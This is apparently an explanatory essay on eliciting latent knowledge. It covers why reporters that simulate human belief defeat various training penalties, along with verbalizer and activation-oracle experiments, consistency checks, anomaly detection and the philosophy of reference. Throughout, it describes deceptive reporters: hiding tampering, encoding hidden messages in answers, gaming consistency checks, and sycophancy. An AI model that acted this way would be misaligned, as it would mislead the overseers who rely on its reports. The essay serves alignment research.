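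The penalty fails when the predictor is large enough, because the translation can keep growing with the predictor while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor represents the world as physical fields, a translator has to work up through atoms, molecules and solid bodies to count the people in a room. The Game of Life is a more exact example. A translator has to store the pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells, while a simulator grows more slowly because it stores only how the objects behave. A glider's pattern is short to write down because it has only five cells. But some moving patterns are enormous, and "moves in a straight line" is much shorter than a list of their cells.

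A penalty on computation time does better. To answer a question, the simulator has to run inference in the human model, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. But the lookup also takes time. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, a single answer could depend on a great many of them. The simulator's inference, meanwhile, may be quite fast if the training cases are simple. Some inference is extremely hard, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but both reporters could fail at a problem like that, so it wouldn't separate them. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less discouraging than their earlier ones because they couldn't rule out a clever set of training cases that would give the translator a large enough advantage in speed.

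Researchers could also penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, such as the predicted video, which it computes last. Suppose that a robber puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and that the screen later rips. The translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because people's beliefs depend on it. This would seem to penalise the simulator.

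In the breaker's counterexample, a more careful robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is done, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think it is. The penalty rewards this shortcut if it ever saves time in training.

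Researchers could also penalise reporters that work with too many predictors, because a translator fits only one. To find the diamond, a translator might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and that test would produce gibberish in a predictor with a different internal layout. A simulator needs only the video, so it works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. But a simulator could avoid this penalty by including a description of one predictor and giving nonsense answers when used with any other. The description adds little length if the predictor follows simple rules, as the one in the Game of Life does.

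### What the prize contest added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the original ELK report, offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and paid out $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* sorts the proposals into families and gives a counterexample for each.

One family of proposals would reward a reporter for answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes, because the direct translator's answers should vary more than the human simulator's. For example, the same video could come from a world where the diamond is safe or one where a hacked camera hides a theft. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, while the direct translator's answers differ.

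A simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, a number used to generate random choices. Suppose people who watched the video would think there was a 70% chance that a guard outside the camera's view was awake. The simulator scrambles the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "awake" if the number is below 0.7. It settles other uncertain details in the same way, while making sure that all its answers describe one world that fits the video. The answers change with the predictor's state and look reasonable to people, but they contain no information about the guard.

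Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter for useful answers, since random answers should not be useful. For example, the reporter could be rewarded when its answers help a second AI reconstruct the predictor's activations. But the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Strict limits on phrasing and made-up details would make this harder, and the Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that included them. It still thought that some worlds would leave enough details undecided to carry a message.

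Rewarding answers that are useful to people backfires. The simulator works out the whole future video, then describes a world in which people would expect that video. Someone who believes the description and reasons as people normally do will predict the video well. An honest report that the camera is showing a fake could leave them less sure of what it will show next.

Sam Marks proposes requiring a translator's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until the movement fits between two frames of the video. The world changes only slightly from one attempt to the next, and so do an honest translator's answers. The simulator answers "gone" until the attempt that is too fast to see, then jumps to "safe". Penalizing such jumps requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural choice is the change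 in the predictor's activations. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding a "not" could describe a very different world while barely changing the activations. An honest translator's answers would then jump too.

Some entrants proposed searching a reporter for signs that it contains a model of human belief. The search would fail on a simulator so scrambled that nobody can extract the human model from it. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, a scrambled simulator could still be simpler than a translator, so a penalty on complexity would not remove it.

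### Why translation might win anyway

The counterexamples assume the worst about the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful despite them. A translator can save computation by reusing inference that the predictor has already done. This saving may increase as the predictor gets larger, which could give honest translation a lasting advantage. Penalties for inconsistent answers might add to that advantage. By the end, they were no longer sure that the problem involved a fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. His co-authors held different views.

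Many machine-learning researchers expect honesty to be easier than this, because a system that starts out honest would need only small changes to stay honest. One group of contest entries applied this idea by proposing training a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors. The first predictor is simple enough that translating it is the easiest way to answer. Each later reporter needs only a small update to the previous translation, while switching to simulating people would take a larger change.

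The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor might start using a second, very different way of predicting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that had modeled gliders might start to model cells. The reporter would then need a whole new translation, and simulating people could be a shorter addition than that translation. The result would be a mixed reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates human answers for the rest. Such a reporter would be hard to check, because people who saw its honest answers might trust the simulated ones too.

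### Whether trained reporters read the model or guess

Early experiments tested whether a network's activations track the truth even when its answers are wrong. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually found the right answer anyway. The researchers evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than the ones used to train the probe.

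In the same year, Fabien Roger and colleagues built four text datasets about measurement tampering, in which every measurement can indicate success even though the intended outcome never happened. Their methods for detecting faked successes beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left room for improvement. In both projects, the researchers knew the truth, and the probes only had to sort cases into true and false.

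A reporter that answers open questions needs a command of language, and a model with that ability usually has knowledge of its own. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activations and describes them in words. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether these descriptions contain anything that the input text alone would not provide. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a copy of the model without further training, and latent interpretation tuning (LIT), which trains the copy to answer questions about activations. The questions were about simple facts, such as a country's currency. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question but no activations.

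| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had a language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method did about as well as LIT on most question types. A verbalizer could therefore get its results by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge, a shortcut called text inversion.

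To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model on their biographies. LIT got the country right 72% of the time when each person's details fitted the background their name suggested, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details among the names. After the shuffle, the verbalizers' answers matched the original, stereotypical details better than the ones the target had learned. Much like a human simulator, they gave the answer someone might guess from the visible evidence. With made-up countries, foods and games, both methods scored zero on everything.

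The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the activations may not have held the facts in an easily readable form. In a later version with at most ten possible values for each detail, a probe trained on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. The reverse experiment avoids this problem. The researchers taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the target model, so a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%. Lucky guesses among ten options could account for some of this, but the options themselves must have come from the verbalizer.

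### Same words, different model

Tests on models trained to conceal a word provide evidence that verbalizers can do better. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples of several kinds of task. They then tested them on 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. The verbalizers had not been given activations from any fine-tuned model during training, but they named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. They could not have found the word by recovering the text of the prompts, because the prompts didn't contain it.

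*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a stricter comparison using another kind of verbalizer, trained to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), processed the same text, and the verbalizer gave three different answers. Across twelve such copies, made from four base models, it stated the concealed word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. A verbalizer that used activations only as a random seed could also give different answers, but it would hardly ever land on the concealed word, so these answers must depend on what the activations contain.

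Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, also held the words fixed and got a much worse result. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one that lacked a necessary fact. For example, one version gave the length and width of a swimming pool and the other gave only its area. They collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the target model's reasoning on both versions. For each phrase, they gave the oracle the activations from each version and asked whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported a gap 59% of the time when there was none.

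The oracle may have had little to find. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of this test as one in which the target model doesn't recognise the gap itself. If so, an oracle that reported the gap would be solving the problem instead of reading the model. A second experiment by Jakkli and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They started with cases in which an oracle had correctly given the reason a model was about to change its mind, then edited the earlier reasoning so that the reason would be different. In 15 edited cases, every correct new answer repeated a keyword that appeared just before the words being examined.

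The same researchers tried the oracles on Chinese models that contain information about politically sensitive events but withhold it or give false answers. The oracle revealed the censored facts, but it was a fine-tuned copy of the same model and already contained them. It revealed them even more readily when it received no activations, apparently because fine-tuning had weakened the censorship. An oracle's answer can therefore be true and match information in the target model even if the oracle did not read it from the target's activations.

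Some of the poor results come from how researchers score the oracles. Bauer and colleagues noticed that oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when that was the right answer, and its AUC was 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had also used AUC on a similar task and got only 0.60, so scoring doesn't explain all of the poor results. Better training data and other changes raised the oracles' average score on a new set of tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal. The oracles they trained for narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

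A verbalizer can also miss something that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested oracles trained on the word-hiding models themselves. Some became unable to report the word that had been present throughout their training, although an ordinary oracle could still recover it from the activations. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a linear probe could detect information about a hint in the activations, but none of three verbalizing methods turned that information into text that a monitor could use. So if a verbalizer doesn't mention a thief, that is only weak evidence that the predictor hasn't detected one.

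### Simulating a better judge

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* accepts that the model will learn to satisfy its evaluators and tries to change which evaluator it satisfies. Each training prompt describes the flawed evaluator that gives the feedback. At deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on political writing labelled with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then gave it the new label "UNBIASED". An AI grader rated 64.8% of its answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels, so the content of the labels mattered. But the original model had scored 82.0% before any training on slanted text, and the labels made up for only part of the drop.

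The second experiment tested sycophancy. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and *s* points for agreeing, where *s* was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in the prompt stated its level. At deployment, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. In six of the nine training runs the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed sycophantic. The deployment prompt went only modestly beyond the training data, because honesty had already earned more points than agreement whenever *s* was below 1.

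Both experiments test an idea that several entrants to the ELK contest had proposed, although neither involves a reporter that reads another model's state. The entrants wanted to train a model on a series of increasingly careful human judgements, each labelled with its place in the series, and then ask it for a judgement from far beyond the end. The Alignment Research Center replied that the simplest way to fit such data is to model the process that produced the judgements. If that process could never produce a judge as good as the one requested, the model has nothing to imitate, and its answers could be bad in ways that nobody had trained against. The arithmetic experiment doesn't test this case, because its ideal judge only has to add single digits.

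## Checking answers against each other

A human simulator gives the answers people expect, so people who examine its answers one at a time won't catch it. But someone who can't judge either of two answers may still see that they can't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this as a way to test models that are better than any available judge. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Seeing the mistake requires no opinion about the team, because any team must survive the group stage to win the tournament.

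A consistency check has two parts that people can verify for themselves: a relation *P* between inputs, and a relation *Q* that must then hold between the true answers. A model *f* is consistent if, for all inputs,

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

A single violation shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Passing the check doesn't show that any answer is right.

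The simplest checks compare answers to related questions about one situation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten of them. Five are shown here with questions about the vault:

| Check | What the answers must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is the diamond safe?" and "Is the diamond unharmed and in its place?" get the same probability |
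| Negation | P(safe) + P(not safe) = 1 |
| Consequence | P(a thief took the diamond) ≤ P(the diamond is gone) |
| Conditional | P(tampering) × P(gone, given tampering) = P(tampering and gone) |
| Expected evidence | P(gone) = P(gone, given tampering) × P(tampering) + P(gone, given no tampering) × P(no tampering) |

These checks would catch a reporter that made up each answer separately. They wouldn't catch the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe, because it takes all its answers about a video from one model of human belief, and probabilities from a single Bayes net are always consistent with each other. Real people sometimes rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. A simulator that copied this mistake would fail the checks, but training it to pass them might only produce a more consistent simulator.

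### Inconsistencies in strong models

Fluri and his co-authors tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Even a beginner knows that some pairs of positions must have the same score. For example, if a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating it should not change the score. The score should also stay the same after a player makes the only legal move, or the move that Leela recommends.

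| Check | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

In one position, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. Large failures like this were rare, but giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to make the scores disagree found up to nine times as many failures as testing random positions did. A reporter's failure rate on random scenes could likewise understate its failure rate on plans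 that a search procedure picked because they looked good.

The same researchers found cruder mistakes in the language models of 2023. GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, and GPT-3.5 sometimes denied a defendant bail but granted it after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record. A year later, Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, on questions from forecasting websites. They counted a violation if it was at least as bad as assigning probabilities that add up to 110% to two outcomes when exactly one must happen. By this standard, o1-mini failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks.

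Newer models do much better, at least when they can work out the answers from records in the prompt. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models questions such as how likely a news report is to be true, given its source's track record. In separate calls, the models also estimated how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful or careless. If a model gives the source a 70% chance of being careful, and the report a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 40% if it is careless, its direct answer should be 75%. The direct answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the figures implied by their other estimates by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger gaps, and rewording the questions didn't remove them.

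In every model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62, so the gaps were useful warnings. But you couldn't tell from a gap which figure to trust. On Gemini's most inconsistent answers, the combined figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer had the smaller average error. Even when the two figures almost agreed, the direct answers were off on average by the equivalent of 5 to 10 percentage points near even odds.

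The predictor itself may also be inconsistent. If Leela scores a board differently after it is rotated, an honest translator should report both scores. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate how strongly language models believe various statements, and found little exact coherence among the estimates. A strict consistency check could therefore reject an honest translator and pass a human simulator.

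### Comparing answers across scenes

A simulator's answers about one video are consistent with each other, so Christiano and colleagues compare answers about different videos. Suppose that in two almost identical scenes, a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, but the screen later rips in only one. A simulator reports the theft only in the scene with the rip. People can't see behind the intact screen, but they know that a rip can't cause a theft that happened an hour earlier. If the reporter keeps giving different answers in such pairs, it is probably reporting what people can detect.

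People can also compare a reporter's answers with conditional probabilities they already know. For example, an object on a table now will probably still be there a minute later. So people can collect the scenes in which the reporter says the diamond is on the pedestal at minute 10, and count how often it says the diamond is still there at minute 11. They don't need an exact figure, and may know only that one event makes another more likely, or that a probability lies between 20% and 60%. But people's expectations contain mistakes, so it is hard to decide how much disagreement to allow. Allowing too little would penalize a reporter for being right where people are wrong, while allowing too much would let almost any answers pass.

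Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example, in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. In a certain set of scenes, the vault stops the robber 1% of the time. Another 1% of the time, it tampers with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened, which means the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. An action X, such as reading the same memory location over and over, seems harmless but can corrupt nearby memory, which is a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this, and assigns a 49% probability to tampering when X happens. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still put the probability at 1%. When X happens, the predictor therefore assigns a 50% probability to the diamond looking safe, while people assign 2%.

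The human simulator relies on the predictor for how often each video occurs, and on the human model for what the video means. When X happens, half of the videos show a safe-looking diamond. People can think of two explanations, a successful defence and tampering, and consider them equally likely. The simulator reports tampering in 50% × 50% = 25% of scenes with X, and a safe diamond in another 25%. It hardly ever reports both, because either explanation is enough to account for the video. In the human model, both happen in 0.01% of scenes and at least one happens in 1.99%, so the simulator reports both for about 0.5% of safe-looking videos, or 0.25% of all scenes with X. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the last figure, but the difference doesn't affect their argument.

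| When X happens | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Diamond safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6% | 0.5% |

No single answer from the simulator looks strange. But over many scenes, tampering and successful defence seem to occur together less often than chance would predict, and people know of no reason why they should. The pattern arises because the simulator generates the videos with one model and explains them with another, the human model. Safe-looking videos are rare under the human model but turn out to be common, so the simulator has to divide a large number of them between tampering and successful defence, either of which can explain a video without the other.

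The pattern reverses if people overestimate how often the diamond looks safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give tampering and defence a 50% chance each, and so a 75% chance that the diamond looks safe, while the predictor's probability is only 10%. The simulator then reports each event in about 6.7% of scenes and both in 3.3%, more than seven times the rate expected if the events were independent. People can therefore tell which kind of correlation to penalize by checking whether they over- or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. An honest translator may also report some negative correlation, for instance if the vault has the resources for only one of the two actions, but in cases like the first example, the simulator's will be stronger. The check still depends on people noticing X, which could take a lot of work.

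### A reporter that plays for consistency

Training against such checks would reward a reporter for looking consistent by any standard people can apply. Christiano and colleagues tentatively conclude that a dishonest reporter could do this, and that doing so would need less computation than honest translation.

In the example with X, a dishonest reporter could report tampering in about 29% of scenes, a safe diamond in 29%, and both in 8.6%. Two unrelated events would produce exactly these figures, and the diamond would still look safe half the time, but the direct translator's figures are 49% and 1%. The reporter would have to report both events in about 17% of safe-looking videos, where people would expect 0.5%. Its individual answers would score somewhat worse, but a strong enough penalty for suspicious correlations would make the change worthwhile.

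More generally, the reporter starts with the simulator's answers and searches for pairs of events whose correlation would look suspicious. It then adjusts its answers to offset those correlations without changing what the answers imply about the video. It could even overcorrect and look more consistent than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues had very little idea whether this would rule out methods based on consistency. They suspect that some dishonest strategy can always pass consistency checks, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice, people choosing between consistent stories also seem to need a preference for simple models that have worked before.

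Honesty might take less computation than lying because a reporter answering about one video doesn't know which other videos people will compare it with, much like a suspect questioned in a separate room. The number of possible comparisons grows exponentially, and a liar might have to prepare for many of them. But most of that preparation uses only the human model, which may be tiny compared with the predictor. Working out which way people are wrong about X does seem to require running the predictor on several scenes, though a model of intermediate size might reveal the same mistakes. If the human model has *N* variables, the intermediate one 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*, a reporter could consult the intermediate model many times and still do far less work than a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues call their counterargument "very far from watertight", and think some check may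 yet give honest translation a large advantage.

Paleka and colleagues built something similar to this dishonest reporter when they tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their system asked GPT-4o mini several related questions, then adjusted the probabilities until nobody could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more accurate or better on other checks. Across ordinary forecasters, consistency had been a good sign of accuracy. On one set of questions, errors on the conditional check had a 0.92 correlation with forecasting errors, although the correlation for the negation check was 0.60 on that set and −0.36 on another. But this correlation did not mean that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate. The researchers note that a forecaster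 could pass the paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence checks by answering 50% to everything. They suggest having an adversary invent new checks that it expects the model to fail.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several experiments in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. Once training has rewarded a reporter for coherence, coherent answers are weaker evidence that it is honest. Christiano and colleagues propose training many different reporters and distrusting any plan if even one of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that goes wrong on new cases will most likely drift towards what a person would say, so one alarming answer should outweigh many reassuring ones. The method fails if training has rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing.

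Adjusting forecasts works better when the method uses the reasoning behind them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) collected a model's related forecasts and written reasoning, and used both to reconcile the forecasts, which improved consistency and accuracy. A model's written reasoning may not match its internal workings, but Christiano and colleagues had hoped to apply a similar idea to those workings.

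### Asking why the answers fit together

A direct translator and a human simulator may both give the answer that a diamond on the pedestal at minute 10 is still there at minute 11. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor itself connects the two facts, while the simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. Christiano and colleagues thought this difference was probably their most promising lead, though they admitted the idea was vague.

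An explanation of why the answers fit is better if it points to a cause, such as a strong connection between two artificial neurons that represent the diamond's presence at the two times, than if it only runs the whole predictor on many scenes and observes that the answers fit. Training could then search for a reporter together with an explanation of its consistency, and favour explanations that are simple or that rest on facts about the predictor. This would tend to count against a reporter that chose its answers just to be consistent, because the explanation would often have to include the reporter's reasoning about what people were checking for.

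In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* turned this into a simpler test of whether the diamond appears safe for the normal reason. People first collect scenes without tampering and find out what inside the predictor makes the diamond's image stay the same. Then they check whether the same explanation holds in a new scene. Normally the image is stable because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image doesn't change but the explanation no longer applies. The explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom, because it depends on the atoms staying in place under small disturbances, and a swap is a very large one. People would not need to translate all of the predictor's concepts to use this test.

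The Game of Life provides a small example of the problem. Two sensors sit 50 cells apart along a diagonal, and in every training example a glider triggers the first and then, exactly 200 steps later, the second. The task is to recognize a new case in which two different gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The sensor readings are the same in both cases, so only the predictor's internal computation can reveal the difference.

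To make this work in general, the Alignment Research Center needed a definition of "explanation", a way to test whether an explanation covers a new case, and a way to find explanations. The center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* gives reasons to think that two quite different mechanisms could be impossible to tell apart in a reasonable time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tried simpler detectors on models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. The detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but not all.

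David Matolcsi, who worked at the center until January 2025, became sceptical of the whole plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he argues that some patterns have no deeper explanation, such as "Obama" following "Barack" in text. A method that accepts such patterns as brute facts might also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked", and could therefore miss deception. A 2026 reply from someone at the center says that the plan has since changed. Researchers there now aim to explain everything a network computes, and to accept brute facts only about the data it learned from. They prefer the simplest facts that will do, which counts against accepting "this model behaves nicely" because that fact is about as complicated as the model itself.

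The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how the center reorganized its work in 2025 around a more concrete goal: calculating a network's average behavior from its weights, at least as well as sampling can estimate it. Sampling, the usual method, means running the network on random inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. Consistency checks on sampled questions rely on the same assumption. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that researchers have an algorithm that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. The center has also launched a public contest to improve on its methods. The test for normal reasons is "mostly on the back burner" while researchers work on the earlier problem of why networks do well in training. Nobody has yet managed to state the idea behind the test as a precise mathematical conjecture.

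In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead the center in 2026, writes that its plan depends on two bets: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding explanations for neural networks is feasible. He thinks the first is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. He puts the chance of the center achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He still believes explanations would help researchers train models according to the causes of what they observe. But the center hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

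## Whether several different mappings can pass every check

Philosophers have long argued that incompatible translations could fit all the evidence anyone could ever collect. If so, the checks described so far might not identify the correct mapping, however many answers people tested.

W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that different translations can pass every check. He imagined a linguist visiting a people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The linguist can test this guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting when speakers agree. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so speakers would agree in the same situations if the word meant either of these. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at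 one of its parts.

The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But the question contains the local word for "same", which also needs a translation. If the linguist translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part", they can translate the word for "same" as "belongs to the same animal as", and the answers still fit. Quine concluded that different translation manuals could all match everything speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other.

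Quine thought that sentences closely tied to what people can see leave the least freedom in translation. "Gavagai", used as a whole sentence, reports that a rabbit is there, and only the reference of the word remains open. But he noted that the sight of a rabbit prompts a speaker to agree, so a good enough counterfeit would prompt the same answer. Similarly, a fake diamond in front of the SmartVault's camera leads the people watching to say that the diamond is there.

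### Swapping what the words refer to

Hilary Putnam gave the argument a mathematical form. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, illustrates it with three words and five things, but three things are enough. Suppose a scene contains only a diamond, a vault and a robber, and that the diamond is inside the vault. Now change what every word refers to:

| Words | Usual reference | New reference |
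|---|---|---|
| "The diamond" | The diamond | The robber |
| "The vault" | The vault | The diamond |
| "The robber" | The robber | The vault |
| "Is inside" | A relation that holds only from the diamond to the vault | A relation that holds only from the robber to the diamond |

These words form nine simple sentences, including odd ones such as "The vault is inside the vault". Only "The diamond is inside the vault" is true under the usual references, and it is also the only true one under the new references. More complicated sentences built with "not", "and", "some" or "every" keep their truth values too. In general, let π send each thing to its replacement, and let *R* be the original relation. The trick is to choose a new relation *R*′ so that

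*R*(*x*, *y*) is true if and only if *R*′(π(*x*), π(*y*)) is true.

In a single scene, *R*′ could be an ordinary relation. If the robber wants only the diamond and no one else wants anything, "is inside" could mean "wants". A second scene could rule out this mapping, because the robber will still want the diamond after someone takes it out of the vault. A more contrived relation fits every scene. It holds from the robber to the diamond exactly when the diamond is inside the vault, and similar rules cover the other pairs.

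Putnam's own 1981 example is similar. He lets "cat" refer to cherries and "mat" refer to trees in any possible world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. With suitable choices for the remaining worlds, "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same worlds as before.

This kind of scrambling is harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault. If a mapping preserves the truth value of every sentence in every scene, the answer is still "yes" exactly when the diamond is there. The dangerous mappings preserve truth values only for the sentences that people have checked.

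Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, argued against the idea that a theory could meet every standard people might ever apply and still be false. If such a theory is consistent, logicians can describe a collection of objects that would make it true. If the collection is the right size, they can pair its objects one for one with things in the real world and let the theory's words refer to those things, which makes the theory true. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, traced this argument to a 1922 lecture by the logician Thoralf Skolem about the basic notions of set theory.

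### What might fix the reference

The usual reply is that words have some tie to things beyond the truth of the sentences they appear in. On causal theories, "Neptune" refers to Neptune because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from earlier ones. Putnam objected that such a theory only adds more sentences, and that a permutation can reinterpret "causes" along with every other word. David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the causal link itself has to hold, so an interpretation that breaks the link is wrong even if it makes the sentence "the link holds" true.

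Lewis himself relied on naturalness. Some groupings follow real similarities between things, and he thought that words refer to these natural groups where possible. Rabbits form a natural group, but rabbits seen before noon together with eggs seen after noon do not. This would rule out the contrived version of "is inside". It helps less with an AI whose concepts match ours poorly, since the mapping to a natural human concept might look very contrived when stated in the AI's concepts.

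Simplicity is easier to measure. The scrambled mapping consists of the correct one plus a permutation, which takes extra space to write down. Specifying one of the six permutations of three things takes fewer than three bits, but specifying an arbitrary permutation of 1,000 things takes about 8,500 bits. A penalty on length therefore counts against most scrambled mappings. Several mappings could still tie, and Quine expected countless theories to tie for first place even by the best scientific standards. The penalty also doesn't address the human simulator, which isn't a scrambled version of the correct mapping and may be shorter.

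### An interpretation made to fit the teacher

A contributor to an AI safety forum applied the argument to ELK. Even if developers had a guarantee that their reporter would always answer by mapping words to parts of the predictor, and would never tamper with the result, training would still favour any mapping that made the human teacher's answers true. Logicians would call those answers true in a model, meaning true under some assignment of references, which need not be the one the teacher intended. The assignment could map "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, as long as the mappings of other words compensated. The predictor can't object to such a mistake, as speakers of either language can when people translate between human languages.

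The author expects more of these scrambled mappings when the predictor is large compared with the set of the teacher's answers. Collecting more answers helps because few things in nature have exactly the same structure, so most scrambled mappings will eventually fail. Penalising complexity also helps.

But two kinds of reporter could survive both measures. If the predictor contains a model of how people reason, a reporter might use that model to predict what the teacher would say. Another reporter might first work out the teacher's answer and then construct a mapping that makes it true. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that such a mapping exists for any consistent set of sentences in standard logic, and logicians have procedures for building one. The author calls reporters of this second kind "Gödelizers".

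A Gödelizer can produce a mapping to justify any consistent set of answers, so a mapping produced after the answers is poor evidence for them. People could insist on seeing one mapping in advance and applying it to every question. The author thinks a penalty on computing time might encourage a reporter to reuse its mappings, but doubts that training could easily require a single mapping for everything.

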